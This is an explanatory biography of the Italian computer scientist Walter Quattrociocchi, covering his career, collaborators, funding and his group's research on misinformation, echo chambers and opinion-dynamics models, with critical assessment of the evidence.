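# Walter Quattrociocchi: career, collaborators and major works

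## How did Quattrociocchi come to lead a research center at Sapienza?

Walter Quattrociocchi is an Italian computer scientist and a full professor at Sapienza University of Rome, where he leads the Center of Data Science and Complexity for Society (CDCS). He works in computational social science, which uses large data sets, network analysis and mathematical models to study social behaviour. A network here is a set of points, such as people or web pages, and the links between them, such as friendships or messages.

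He is best known for his work on misinformation, false or unsupported claims that circulate whether or not anyone means to deceive. *The spreading of misinformation online*, which he and his colleagues published in 2016, had about 2,300 citations on Google Scholar by July 2023, according to the CV he filed that month with Sapienza University of Rome. Much of the press coverage listed on his Sapienza staff page concerns echo chambers, groups whose members mostly encounter and share views like their own. Since 2025 he has also drawn attention for arguing that large language models (LLMs) imitate judgment without exercising it. LLMs, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce text.

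Before he studied Facebook and ChatGPT, Quattrociocchi started in theoretical computer science and opinion dynamics, the mathematical modelling of how people's opinions change as they interact.

### Degrees and posts

Most of the dates below come from Quattrociocchi's 2023 CV. He received his last promotion after signing it, so that date comes from the university's records.

| Dates | Degree or post | Institution |
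|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Bachelor's degree in computer science | University of Siena |
| 2009 | Master's degree in computer science | University of Parma |
| 2012 | Doctorate in logic and computer science | University of Siena |
| January to August 2013 | Postdoctoral researcher | Northeastern University, Boston |
| August 2013 to August 2014 | Research fellow | IMT Lucca |
| August 2014 to August 2017 | Assistant professor, fixed term | IMT Lucca |
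| September 2017 to August 2020 | Assistant professor, tenure track | Ca' Foscari University of Venice |
| September to October 2020 | Associate professor | Ca' Foscari University of Venice |
| November 2020 to December 2023 | Associate professor | Sapienza University of Rome |
| From December 2023 | Full professor | Sapienza University of Rome |

The computer scientists Elena Lodi at Siena and Nicola Santoro at Carleton University in Ottawa supervised Quattrociocchi's doctorate. In Boston he worked under Alessandro Vespignani, a physicist known for modelling epidemics on networks.

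The Boston and Lucca entries on his CV overlap. Besides the postdoctoral job, the CV lists a visit to Vespignani's laboratory from June 2013 to June 2014, but his job at Lucca, a graduate school in Tuscany, formally began in August 2013. A preprint from July 2013 already lists both affiliations. The committee that later assessed him for promotion accepted the visit and counted about 15 months in Boston over two stays, the first in early 2012. It is unclear how he divided his time between the two cities while the positions overlapped.

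From 2014 Quattrociocchi ran the Laboratory of Computational Social Science in Lucca, then the Laboratory of Data and Complexity in Venice, and then the CDCS from his arrival in Rome in 2020. He was an associate professor when he took charge of the center and became a full professor three years later.

In July 2023 Sapienza opened a competition for two full professorships in computer science, and four of its associate professors applied. The selection committee unanimously chose Quattrociocchi and one other candidate, according to its report of 15 November (Sapienza University of Rome, *Relazione finale*, 2023). His marks add up to 79 out of 100, the highest of the four, although both unsuccessful candidates scored higher on publications. The committee rated the impact of his papers excellent but their fit with computer science only good, while it rated the fit excellent for each of the other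 three. He also lost half the points for teaching and service, because his CV documented no service to the university. He won on his marks for recognition, projects and time abroad.

Sapienza University of Rome's board approved the appointment on 19 December, in *Deliberazione N. 439/23* (2023). It had already set 21 December 2023 as the starting date for winners of this type of competition, subject to a final legal check, so that is the most likely date he became a full professor.

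### Why the order of contacts matters

Santoro specializes in distributed computing, the study of what separate machines can work out by passing messages. One problem in that field is a network whose links come and go, such as buses that exchange data only when they pass each other. *Time-Varying Graphs and Dynamic Networks* (2010), by Casteigts, Flocchini, Quattrociocchi and Santoro, offered a common language for such cases. The journal version came out in 2012.

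An ordinary network diagram shows who is linked to whom. A time-varying graph adds a lifetime and two functions. The presence function $\rho(e,t)$ equals 1 when link $e$ is available at time $t$ and 0 when it is not. The latency function $\zeta(e,t)$ gives the time it takes to cross the link. A route through such a network, which the authors call a journey, is a chain of links $e_1, e_2, \dots$ with departure times $t_1, t_2, \dots$ Each link must be present at its departure time, and each departure must wait for the previous arrival:

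$$t_{i+1} \geq t_i + \zeta(e_i, t_i)$$

Suppose A meets B on Monday and B meets C on Tuesday. News that A has on Monday can reach C through B, but news that C has on Tuesday cannot reach A, because the only meeting between A and B is already over. Since each meeting is two-way, a diagram of the week shows a chain, A–B–C, along which news could apparently travel in either direction. Casteigts and colleagues make the general point that time gives a network a direction even when its links have none.

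The problem can be worse with four people. If B meets C on Monday, and A meets B and C meets D on Tuesday, then neither A nor D can reach the other that week, though the diagram still connects them. Removing the times from the record can add false routes but never hides real ones. Working out who could have passed a rumour to whom therefore requires the times as well as the links.

Adding time also means that distance can be measured in three ways. The shortest journey has the fewest steps, the foremost arrives earliest, and the fastest takes the least time from departure to arrival. These can be three different journeys. For example, a message that leaves on Friday and arrives within the hour is faster than one that leaves on Monday and arrives on Wednesday, even though it arrives later.

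The authors describe their main contribution as integration, and note that other researchers had already defined journeys under names such as "time-respecting path" and "temporal path". They added a single formalism and a classification of changing networks by what each kind guarantees, for instance that everyone can eventually reach everyone else. The four authors are listed alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who did what.

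### Gossip, then media

Quattrociocchi began his other early line of research in 2008, before finishing his doctorate. He worked with the social scientist Rosaria Conte and her colleague Mario Paolucci on simulated societies in which agents judge one another partly by hearsay. Conte's theory distinguishes image, what an agent itself thinks of another, from reputation, what it hears that others think. In their 2009 papers, they were already studying misinformation in these simulations, asking how image and reputation each hold up under "informational cheating", when many agents pass on false reports.

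He then extended his work on gossip to include mass media, with Conte and Lodi. In the acknowledgements of *Opinions within Media, Power and Gossip* (2011), they thank "the Italian anomaly and the Italian media for inspirations and insights". The anomaly is probably Silvio Berlusconi, who was then both prime minister and the dominant figure in private television.

The fullest version of the model is the one that Quattrociocchi, Caldarelli and Scala (2013), in *Influence of media on collective debates*, set out and then published in *Scientific Reports* in 2014 as *Opinion dynamics on interacting networks*. Guido Caldarelli and Antonio Scala are physicists. In their model every person holds an opinion $x$ between 0 and 1, and every media outlet carries a message $y$ on the same scale. At each step person $i$ picks a neighbour $j$ at random and updates:

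$$x_i^{t+1} = x_i^t + \mu\,(x_j^t - x_i^t)\,\theta\big(\sigma - |x_j^t - x_i^t|\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the tolerance, the largest gap across which people still listen to each other. The function $\theta$ is 1 if the gap is smaller than the tolerance and 0 if it is larger. The factor $\mu$, set to 0.3, is the share of the gap that a person closes in one step. Modellers call this rule bounded confidence. It comes from earlier work by Guillaume Deffuant, Gérard Weisbuch and others. People respond to outlets by the same rule, with $y$ in place of $x_j$.

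A person starts at 0.40 with a tolerance of 0.25. A friend at 0.60 is 0.20 away, which is within range, so the person moves to 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.46. A friend at 0.80 would have no effect.

If the same person, now at 0.46, comes across an outlet at 0.20, nothing happens because the gap of 0.26 is just too wide. Had the outlet come first, it would have pulled the person from 0.40 to 0.34, and the friend at 0.60 would then have been out of range. The order of the two contacts therefore determines whether the person ends up at 0.46 or 0.34. Order also mattered with A, B and C, but for a different reason.

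The model's new feature was how media outlets behave. Each outlet looks at the most followed of the outlets it is linked to. It moves its message towards that leader's if the link is friendly and away from it if the link is hostile, but never beyond 0 or 1. For example, an outlet at 0.10 with a hostile leader at 0.50 in range would shift to −0.02, so it stops at 0.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues ran the model with 10,000 people for 5,000 steps and averaged each setting over 100 random starts. When outlets only copied successful ones, greater tolerance led to agreement, and everyone converged on one opinion once $\sigma$ reached about 0.5, as in the older model without media. When half the links between outlets were hostile, opinions scattered at low tolerance, drew together somewhat in the middle range, and scattered again at high tolerance. Even at $\sigma = 1$, where everyone listens to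 everyone, the population never settled, because people kept being pulled between opposing outlets. A fully trusting person at 0.50 who hears an outlet at 1 moves to 0.65, then hears one at 0 and drops to 0.455, and keeps shifting as long as the outlets stay apart. The researchers compared the result to the public disputes over chemtrails and over vaccines and autism.

The comparison is only suggestive. The model contains no data, and the authors chose the share of hostile links, one half, for simplicity. A simulated world whose broadcasters are built to repel each other is also likely to stay divided. The authors seem to use the same tolerance for people and outlets. If so, raising it widens the range over which rival outlets push each other away, which causes some of the disagreement at high tolerance. The simulation does show that lasting disagreement doesn't require closed minds, since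 very open ones can produce it too if their sources compete.

### From simulated people to Facebook users

Nobody could tell from such a model alone what a real person's tolerance is, or whether people have anything like one. Surveys help only a little, because they record what people report about themselves at one moment and seldom what they had just read or who had passed it on.

Facebook data offered another approach. The site's Graph API, an interface through which programs could request data, gave researchers access to the posts on public pages and to the likes and comments under them. Each like links a user to a post, and each post belongs to a page with a recognisable subject. With enough of these records, a researcher can measure how much a user keeps to one kind of content instead of assuming a value for $\sigma$. Posts and comments are also timestamped, so the data preserve the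 order of events, which a flattened network loses.

Quattrociocchi made the move at Lucca in 2014, the year he began to head a laboratory there. One of the first results was *Social determinants of content selection in the age of (mis)information* (2014), which he wrote with Caldarelli, Scala and two younger researchers, Alessandro Bessi and Michela Del Vicario. It cites both the gossip papers with Conte and Facebook's guide to the Graph API, last accessed in January 2014. Conspiracy stories had served as illustrations for the media model, and by 2015 his group was measuring them in *Science vs conspiracy*.

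The new data also had limits. Liking a post doesn't necessarily mean believing it, and people who read without clicking leave no trace on a public page. The records also don't show which posts a user saw and passed over, so they cannot by themselves separate a person's taste from Facebook's choice of what to display. The models made every cause visible but included no real people. He continued to work with them, publishing a simulation of confirmation bias in 2017 and a paper subtitled *Fitting models to data* in 2023.

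## Who has worked with him, and what do his group and its center do?

Quattrociocchi needed only one or two co-authors for the gossip and media models. Following thousands of Facebook users across hundreds of pages required more people, and from 2014 he had a team.

### Three groups in three cities

The Laboratory of Computational Social Science in Lucca had four doctoral students and one postdoc, according to Quattrociocchi's 2023 CV for Sapienza University of Rome. The Laboratory of Data and Complexity in Venice had two assistant professors, three postdocs and three doctoral students. When he signed the CV, the CDCS in Rome had 10 people.

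The Center for Data Science and Complexity for Society has grown since. Its website, which counts papers up to 2025, lists 15 people: Quattrociocchi, two assistant professors, two researchers and ten doctoral candidates. Six of the doctoral candidates had been his master's students at Sapienza. None of the three postdocs he was mentoring in 2023 is listed.

Its stated aim is to study how information flows and how people behave on digital platforms, using data science, network theory, cognitive science and computational modelling. It summarizes its method as "We do not speculate—we measure." It also aims to influence how companies build platforms and how governments regulate them, and presents itself as a meeting place for researchers, engineers, regulators and civil society.

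The center says it is among the most cited in the world in its field but gives no comparison with others. It reports more than 20,000 citations as of about 2025. That total probably includes work from before Quattrociocchi arrived in Rome, since the center's account of its research begins with the 2016 misinformation paper. He alone had 14,346 citations on Google Scholar in July 2023, and 6,167 on Scopus, which covers fewer kinds of publication.

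### The students from Lucca

The CV lists four doctoral students from the Lucca years: Alessandro Bessi, Michela Del Vicario, Ana Lucía Schmidt and Fabiana Zollo. *The spreading of misinformation online* has Del Vicario, Bessi and Zollo as its first three authors.

Del Vicario came from mathematics, with a master's degree from Sapienza in 2013, and wrote a doctoral thesis on how confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits what one already believes, helps to create echo chambers. Quattrociocchi and the physicist Guido Caldarelli supervised the thesis, which Del Vicario finished in 2016 before staying on in Lucca as a postdoc. Besides the 2016 paper, Del Vicario was first author of studies of emotion in echo chambers, the Brexit debate on Facebook and the early detection of topics likely to attract false stories. The last of these, from 2019, is the most recent article in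 an online bibliography, *Michela Del Vicario*, which also lists a 2022 data set drawn from Italian newspapers. Del Vicario's present post is unclear.

Zollo followed Quattrociocchi to Venice and stayed there when he left. She received her doctorate in November 2016, according to IMT Lucca's *Fabiana Zollo*, and joined the Venice laboratory, first as a postdoc and from 2018 as an assistant professor. Her papers with him include *Debunking in a world of tribes* (2017) and several on the emotional tone of online discussion. By 2023 she was an associate professor at Ca' Foscari and ran her own group, the Laboratory of Data Science for Society, according to a profile titled *Fabiana Zollo*. She has also done separate advisory work, with the European Food Safety Authority from 2019 and with a government working group on Covid-19 disinformation from 2020.

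Bessi earned his doctorate at IUSS Pavia under Quattrociocchi's supervision and was first author of *Science vs conspiracy* and most of the other early Facebook papers. Schmidt finished in Lucca in 2018 and spent a year as a postdoc in Venice. She was first author of *Anatomy of news consumption on Facebook* (2017) and a 2018 study of the vaccination debate.

### Scala and Cinelli

Antonio Scala has been the most constant of the senior collaborators. He is an author on at least 24 of the 48 journal papers on Quattrociocchi's 2023 CV, starting with the one on the media model. Scala trained in physics and computer science in Naples, then earned a doctorate at Boston University under H. Eugene Stanley, according to the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' profile of him. Stanley later wrote a paper on confirmation bias with Scala and Quattrociocchi, so Scala may have introduced them.

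Scala specializes in statistical physics, which explains how large systems behave through the interactions of their parts. He and Quattrociocchi have also applied it to physical networks, including power grids and networks that repair themselves after damage. Scala's *Personal Page* at the Institute for Complex Systems, part of Italy's National Research Council (CNR), lists him as a research director. The CDCS also lists him as a researcher.

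Caldarelli worked with both of them on the media model and on most of the big Facebook studies. The last journal papers on the CV that list him as an author date from 2017, the year Quattrociocchi left Lucca.

Matteo Cinelli arrived a year later and became as central to the second half of the work as the Lucca students had been to the first. He co-wrote at least 16 of the 19 journal papers on the CV from 2020 to mid-2023. For his doctorate in engineering management at the University of Rome Tor Vergata, he studied how the structure of a network relates to the traits of its members.

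Quattrociocchi's CV lists Cinelli as his postdoc from 2018, but the CNR employed Cinelli at first, on a project to monitor social media. According to his own CV, from May 2023, Cinelli moved to Ca' Foscari only in May 2020, six months before Quattrociocchi went to Rome. Cinelli joined him at Sapienza in December 2021 as an assistant professor, and the center still lists him at that rank. He was first author of *The COVID-19 social media infodemic* (2020), on the flood of true and false information that accompanied the epidemic, and of *The echo chamber effect on social media* (2021).

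Edoardo Loru is among the newest collaborators. He was a master's student in 2022/23, then became a doctoral candidate at the center. He is first author of *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), the group's best-known paper on AI. The paper has nine authors, with Quattrociocchi listed last, according to the *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) of co-author Niccolò Di Marco.

### How to read the order of names

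According to Quattrociocchi's CV, the last author on a paper is the principal investigator, who leads the project and usually secures its funding. This convention is common in the laboratory sciences, where the first author has usually done most of the hands-on work. By that reading, Del Vicario did the largest part of the work on the 2016 paper and Quattrociocchi directed it.

Quattrociocchi is the last author on 23 of the 48 journal papers, which fits his position as head of a laboratory. But the CV's rule that the last author led the study doesn't work for the whole list. Theoretical computer scientists often list names alphabetically, which would put him last on a 2015 paper with Brunetti and Lodi whether or not he led it. *The echo chamber effect on social media* also lists its five authors alphabetically. If the rule holds for the infodemic paper, its last author, Scala, led one of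 the studies that the CDCS presents as its own.

### Who pays for the research

In Lucca, Quattrociocchi mostly worked as a team member on projects of the European Union. Not all of them concerned social media. One tried to forecast financial crises and another to use plants as sensors. From 2016 he began to bring in grants as principal investigator. These are the projects for which his 2023 CV gives a sum:

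| Dates | Funder or project | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Extrapola, a private company | €65,000 |
| 2018–2019 | Open Society Foundation, ARENA project | €60,000 |
| 2019–2020 | European Union, QUEST project on science communication | €1.2 million in all |
| 2021 | Google | 30,000 |
| 2021 | Facebook | 25,000 |
| From 2021 | IRIS research coalition | £4.5 million in all, about 1 million for Sapienza |
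| 2023 | Ministry of Health, CRESP project on managing pandemics | 120,000 in all, 20,000 for Sapienza |
| 2023 | MUSMA, under a national research program | 200,000 in all, 80,000 for Sapienza |

Where the table shows no currency, the CV gives none; euros are likely. On QUEST he was an investigator and didn't lead the work.

IRIS, by far the largest of these, is a British-backed coalition set up in connection with the G7. It studies how to counter misinformation about vaccines and climate change, and Quattrociocchi heads its Sapienza unit. The Open Society grant paid for an analysis of the stories that hold echo chambers together. It probably led to a 2020 paper on how Facebook users respond to different styles of journalism, which he wrote with several co-authors, including the journalists Anne Applebaum and Peter Pomerantsev.

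The center has received funding from Google and Facebook, whose platforms it studies. The two companies' grants total 55,000, about a twentieth of Sapienza's share of IRIS and less than the Open Society grant alone. Both came in 2021, after the group had published most of its Facebook studies. Grants this small are unlikely to have influenced the research, and the center interprets its results as showing that opinion divides more sharply on platforms that depend on advertising, which is not flattering to either company.

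The relationship began before the grants, though. In 2019 Quattrociocchi chaired a roundtable in Rome that Facebook had commissioned on "information operations" (organized attempts to manipulate public debate). Researchers in this field also depend on the companies for data, as his group did when it used Facebook's Graph API, and a list of grants doesn't show this dependence.

### Advice to governments

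Italian authorities began to seek his advice during the alarm over "fake news" that followed the Brexit vote and the American election of 2016. In May 2017 he coordinated a round table on fake news at the Chamber of Deputies, chaired by the Chamber's president, Laura Boldrini. From January 2018 to January 2020 he was a scientific adviser to AGCOM, Italy's communications regulator, on how digital platforms affect the supply of information.

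From April 2020 to December 2021, Quattrociocchi coordinated the group on social and economic effects within a ministerial task force on Covid-19 data. During that time he co-wrote a paper on the economic and social consequences of restricting people's movements, which had 986 citations on Google Scholar by July 2023. He sat on the innovation ministry's expert group on hate speech from October 2020 to February 2021, and in June 2023 he joined a health ministry task force on the next pandemic plan.

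Besides these working appointments, he took part in the International Visitor Leadership Program, through which the US State Department invites foreign professionals to tour the country and meet their counterparts. He visited Washington, Dallas, Sacramento and Denver in March 2023 to discuss data-driven policy. The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual meeting in Davos, drew on his research for its global risk reports of 2016 and 2017.

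The CV lists one prize, the Ethic Research Award, which a body called the Ultra-European Network gave him when he lectured there in July 2023. It includes the award among his invited talks and does not explain how the network chose him. The newer CV on his staff page, *Curriculum*, omits the award and adds no later prize.

Quattrociocchi has been an associate editor of *Scientific Reports* since 2021 and of *ACM Transactions on the Web* since 2023. *Scientific Reports*, which has the same publisher as *Nature*, had published nine of his papers by then.

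### Books and a new word

Quattrociocchi wrote his first three popular books with the journalist Antonella Vicini. The first, *Misinformation*, came out in 2016 as a guide to "the society of information and credulity", with a cover line describing him as the "ghostbuster" of online lies. *Liberi di crederci* ("Free to believe it") followed in 2018 and *Polarizzazioni* in 2023.

He wrote a fourth book, *In che mondo vivi* ("What world do you live in", 2025), with Cinelli. It is closer to an introduction to statistics and complex systems, with short chapters on chance, growth, networks and prediction. The publisher plays down AI in its description and attributes the great change to the quantity of data now available. One chapter opens with a section that describes algorithms as "tools, not oracles" and includes a few pages on LLMs.

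Within months he was giving LLMs far more attention. His term "epistemia" refers to the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible language replaces verification. Treccani, Italy's leading encyclopedia publisher, recorded it among the new words of 2026 and credited him, citing a newspaper interview from July 2025. The word's recognition is local so far. In *Epistemia, nuova malattia* (Corriere del Ticino, 2026), Alessio Petralli searched for it, also asked ChatGPT, and concluded that it seemed to circulate almost only in Italian.

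The word has also changed what people invite him to discuss. In May 2026 he spoke at the conference of GARR, Italy's research computing network, on *I limiti dei Large Language Models* ("The limits of large language models"). He and the computer scientist Enrico Nardelli also presented an open letter on AI to the Chamber of Deputies, as Mondo Digitale's *Understanding AI, without illusions* (2026) reports. In June he, Cinelli and Gabriella Pasi of the University of Milano-Bicocca organized a workshop on AI and disinformation for Ital-IA, an Italian AI conference.

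Sapienza held a conference on epistemia in 2026, with speakers from Google, Meta and AGCOM, which Quattrociocchi had once advised. The newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore described an open disagreement in *Back-and-forth between Agcom and Google, on the incorporation of AI*. AGCOM's president, Giacomo Lasorella, announced that the regulator would report Google's AI Mode, which answers search queries with generated text, to the European Commission. He saw a risk to citizens' right to use several sources of information. Diego Ciulli, who handles government affairs for Google in Italy, replied that the feature was a natural development of search and that he didn't think AI would stop people reading newspapers.

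Quattrociocchi told the audience that epistemia was a more complex problem than fake news on social media, and hoped that Treccani would make it the word of the year. He called such meetings between researchers, institutions and platforms a "virtuous circuit". They also give the companies a chance to argue for their own positions. Flavio Arzarello, a policy manager at Meta, argued that Europe had become too fearful of AI and supported the Digital Omnibus, then a proposal to simplify the EU's digital rules.

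## What did his group find about misinformation and echo chambers?

For *The spreading of misinformation online*, the 2016 paper that made Quattrociocchi known, Del Vicario, Bessi and colleagues compiled a list of Facebook pages with help from Facebook groups that debunk hoaxes. The list had 32 pages about conspiracy theories, 35 about science, and two "troll" pages that posted absurd falsehoods to mock gullible readers. The researchers downloaded the pages' posts from 2010 to 2014 and the public reactions to them. They sorted the pages by whether readers could check the claims, and didn't judge whether each claim was true. A science story names its authors and methods, while the origin of a conspiracy theory is often unknown.

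### Who passes a story to whom

The researchers scored each user by likes. If $\varrho$ is the fraction of a user's likes that went to conspiracy posts, the score is

$$\sigma = 2\varrho - 1$$

Each user's score runs from −1 for someone who liked only science posts to 1 for someone who liked only conspiracy posts. To compare two people who shared a story one after the other, the researchers multiplied their scores. Someone who gives 95% of their likes to conspiracy posts scores 0.9 and a friend at 90% scores 0.8, so the link between them scores 0.72. Two science readers can also reach 0.72, because the product of two negative scores is positive. A link between the first person and a science reader at −0.8 scores −0.72.

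Del Vicario and colleagues then rebuilt each story's cascade, the tree of shares starting with the first person to share it. The average link score of a cascade was never below zero. Science and conspiracy stories had similar lifetimes, with a burst of sharing in the first couple of hours and another at about 20 hours. Conspiracy cascades that lasted longer were also bigger, reaching up to 2,422 people, whereas science stories that lasted longer didn't attract more interest. They concluded that stories tend to stay inside echo chambers and that "homogeneity is the primary driver of content diffusion".

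The word "driver" is stronger than the data support. People who share a post from a conspiracy page are mostly people who like conspiracy pages, so neighbouring sharers would have matching scores even if nobody cared who had shared the post before. The largest conspiracy cascades also had an average link score of only about 0.25, the score for two people who each give a quarter of their likes to science.

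The paper's simulation has a similar weakness. In it, people share a story if its content lies within a distance $\delta$ of their own opinion, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with $z$ friends then passes it to about $2\delta z$ of them. If $\langle m \rangle$ people on average share it first, the average cascade is

$$S \approx \frac{\langle m \rangle}{1 - 2\delta z}$$

In *Echo chambers in the age of misinformation* (2015), the paper's preprint, Del Vicario, Bessi and colleagues reported that their model best fit the troll posts with $\delta = 0.015$ and $z = 8$. With these values, each sharer prompts an average of 0.24 more people to share. Starting from about 18.7 first sharers, the formula gives a total of 24.6 people, close to the real average of 23.5. But about three-quarters of that total are first sharers, whose number the researchers took from the data. The simulation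 also misses the stories that spread most widely. Real cascade sizes had a standard deviation of 122, compared with 33 for the simulated ones.

Everyone in the study had reacted to pages from one of two opposed camps, so it can't show what share of Facebook's users live in an echo chamber. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (2024) summarizes the finding as "users on Facebook cluster around two types of pages", which is easy to misread as a claim about users in general.

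The group also sometimes inferred belief from likes. In *Misinformation spreading on Facebook* (2017), a summary of its results, it took conspiracy users' reactions to satirical posts as a sign that they found the posts credible. One parody claimed that chemtrails, the chemicals that planes supposedly spray on the public, contained the active ingredient of Viagra, and some people probably liked it because it was funny.

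### What happened to corrections

In *Debunking in a world of tribes*, Zollo, Bessi and colleagues (2017) moved to American Facebook and a much larger sample: 330 conspiracy pages, 83 science pages and 54 million users over the same five years. They also examined who reacted to the 50,220 posts on 66 debunking pages. They assigned users to the conspiracy or science camp if at least 95% of their likes went to that camp's posts.

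The science camp left 67% of the likes and 52% of the comments on debunking posts, while the conspiracy camp left 6.5% and 3.9%. Of 9.8 million conspiracy users, only 117,736, or 1.2%, interacted with a debunking post. That count probably includes people who only clicked "like", although the paper describes them all as having commented at least once. They can't all have commented, because the conspiracy camp left only about 19,000 comments (3.9% of 488,279).

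Those few became more active on conspiracy pages after their first encounter with debunking. Zollo and colleagues also modelled how long people kept reacting to conspiracy posts. Users who had never commented on a debunking post were 1.76 times as likely to stop at any given time as those who had. The researchers suggested that contact with corrections seemed to increase interest in conspiracy content and recommended a more open, less combative approach.

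The group's evidence that corrections backfire is weak. Someone who stays on conspiracy pages for three years has many more chances to come across a debunking post than someone who leaves after a week. The model gives each user a fixed label, exposed or not, so a long stay can look like a result of exposure when it is the cause. The group also noted that exposed users commented more in general. The study did not assign corrections at random, and many of the users who the group says "ignored" them may never have seen them.

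The paper prints its odd lists of pages in full. The conspiracy list includes InfoWars and David Icke, but also Deepak Chopra, the Gluten Free Society and Dr. Bronner's Magic Soaps. The debunking list includes the fact-checking site Snopes and a page named "Chemtrails are NOT real, idiots are." The study therefore partly tested the effect of mockery, and its results are less informative about polite corrections.

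The two camps also overlapped more than the paper's phrase "highly segregated" suggests. By its totals, at least 7.1 million people liked posts on both science and conspiracy pages. That is more than a third of everyone who liked a conspiracy post.

### Measuring an infodemic

In *The COVID-19 social media infodemic*, Cinelli, Quattrociocchi and colleagues (2020) used epidemic models to study how talk about the new coronavirus spread on five platforms. They collected 1.3 million posts and 7.5 million comments dating from 1 January to 14 February 2020, and treated a person as infected once that person posted about the virus. The key quantity is $R_0$, the number of new cases that each case produces. The talk spreads when $R_0$ is above 1.

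They estimated $R_0$ with two models. The first is SIR, a standard epidemiological model that divides people into susceptible, infected and recovered. Infected people pass the infection on at a rate $\beta$ and recover at a rate $\gamma$, so $R_0 = \beta/\gamma$. The second model just fits a growth curve that slows over time.

| Platform | $R_0$, growth curve | $R_0$, SIR | Reactions per questionable post, relative to a reliable one | Posts with links that matched a rated outlet |
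|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab | 1.42–1.52 | 2.2–2.5 | 3.9 | 47% |
| Reddit | 1.44–1.51 | 2.4–2.8 | 0.55 | 55% |
| YouTube | 1.56–1.70 | 3.2–3.5 | 0.35 | 3.5% |
| Twitter | 1.65–2.06 | 4.0–5.1 | 0.97 | 27% |
| Instagram | 2.02–2.64 | 110–160 | not given | 9% |

Every $R_0$ is above 1, which means only that a growing number of people were posting about Covid, accurately or not. The authors interpreted this as a warning of a possible infodemic. People didn't necessarily start posting because they had seen others' posts. Posting increased around 20 January, the day of the World Health Organization's first situation report, and many people may have been following the news. The two models' estimates for Twitter differ by a factor of about two and a half, and the authors themselves call Instagram's SIR figure unrealistic.

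Cinelli and colleagues compared sources using Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of 2,637 news outlets. Twitter had about 11 posts linking to questionable outlets for every 100 linking to reliable ones. Gab, a lightly moderated platform with a far-right audience, had about 70. On each platform, the running totals of the two kinds of post grew in step, so the researchers concluded that questionable and reliable information spread in the same way. However, two running totals that rise with the same news will nearly always line up, so the match is weak evidence of how any single story spreads. Also, most of the links on YouTube, Instagram and Twitter led to unrated sites, often other social media.

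The conclusion seems to contradict a well-known 2018 study by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral. They took stories that six fact-checking organizations had judged true or false and traced their retweets back to the first tweet, according to MIT Media Lab's *how lies spread online*, an account by one of the three. *AI-driven disinformation* reports that false stories spread farther and faster than true ones across about 126,000 retweet cascades, and that people were responsible for the difference, since bots amplified both at similar rates.

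Quattrociocchi's group replied that this might be specific to Twitter. Its own figures don't support that argument, because it found that questionable and reliable posts on Twitter drew almost the same number of reactions. A better explanation is that the two teams compared different things. Unreliable outlets publish plenty of true stories, and fact-checkers mostly pick claims that have already attracted attention. The false claims they check may well spread more than true ones, even if posts from unreliable outlets as a whole spread no more than those from reliable ones.

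### Two tests for an echo chamber

By 2021 several researchers doubted that echo chambers were common or even existed. In *The echo chamber effect on social media*, Cinelli, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2021) attributed these doubts partly to a shortage of studies comparing platforms. They proposed a measurable definition of echo chambers and applied it to more than a million users of Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and Gab.

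Each user $i$ has a leaning $x_i$ between −1 and 1. On Facebook it is the average leaning of the posts that the user liked, and on the other platforms it is the average political rating of the news outlets that the user linked to. The researchers then tested for homophily, the tendency of people to connect with others like themselves, by averaging the leanings of each user's neighbours:

$$x_i^N = \frac{1}{k_i}\sum_j A_{ij}\,x_j$$

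Here $A_{ij}$ is 1 if user $i$ has a link to user $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $k_i$ is user $i$'s number of links. Suppose Anna has a leaning of 0.8 and follows four people with leanings of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and −0.2. Their average is 2.0 / 4 = 0.5. Bruno, at −0.6, follows people at −0.9, −0.5, −0.4 and 0.2, who average −0.4. If most users resemble Anna or Bruno, a plot of users' leanings against their neighbours' average leanings shows two separate clusters. If Anna's neighbours also averaged −0.4, we could not use her leaning to predict theirs.

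The second test was for biased diffusion. The researchers used the SIR model to simulate a message spreading from one user through each network, then averaged the leanings of everyone who received it. If Anna's message reached five people at 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and −0.1, the average would be 0.5, on her own side. Because the simulation uses the same links as the homophily test, a network that divides into camps on the first test is likely to do so on the second.

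Facebook and Twitter users split into two camps on both tests. Reddit users formed a single left-leaning community, and Gab users a single right-leaning one. Because nearly everyone on Gab leans the same way, Cinelli and colleagues conceded that the whole platform might be one echo chamber.

The result for Reddit depends on their decision to analyse three of its forums separately. These included Politics, which leaned left, and the_donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump. If they had combined these two, they might well have found two camps on Reddit too.

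The most useful comparison is between news readers on Facebook and Reddit, because the subject and the outlet ratings are the same for both. Facebook was again more segregated. But the Facebook data cover many pages over six years, while the Reddit data cover one forum over one year. The researchers also linked users differently. They linked Facebook users who had commented on the same post, but on Reddit they linked users who had replied to each other, and people often reply to disagree. They could assign a leaning to only about a fifth of the Reddit users.

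### Is the algorithm to blame?

The paper doesn't measure advertising, so it can't support the CDCS's claim that "ad-driven" platforms polarize more. It contrasts Reddit, where users can adjust the feed algorithm, with Facebook and Twitter, where, according to the paper, they can't. Reddit also sells advertisements, so the label "ad-driven" doesn't distinguish it from the other two.

The claim about algorithms is uncertain. *Echo Chambers on Social Media* (2020), the preprint, reported support in its abstract for the idea that platforms with news feed algorithms "may elicit the emergence of echo-chambers". The published abstract reports only higher segregation on Facebook, although the main text still includes the claim that such platforms favour echo chambers. The four platforms differ in audience, design and moderation, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Users may also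 have sorted themselves into like-minded groups before any algorithm did.

Experiments are better at separating the two. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta changed what consenting users saw. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for some 23,000 users over three months. Their political attitudes didn't measurably change. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one and also found no significant effect on polarization. Nyhan and colleagues also measured how much of what people normally saw came from like-minded sources. For the typical American user it was about half, which is a large share but far from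 all of it.

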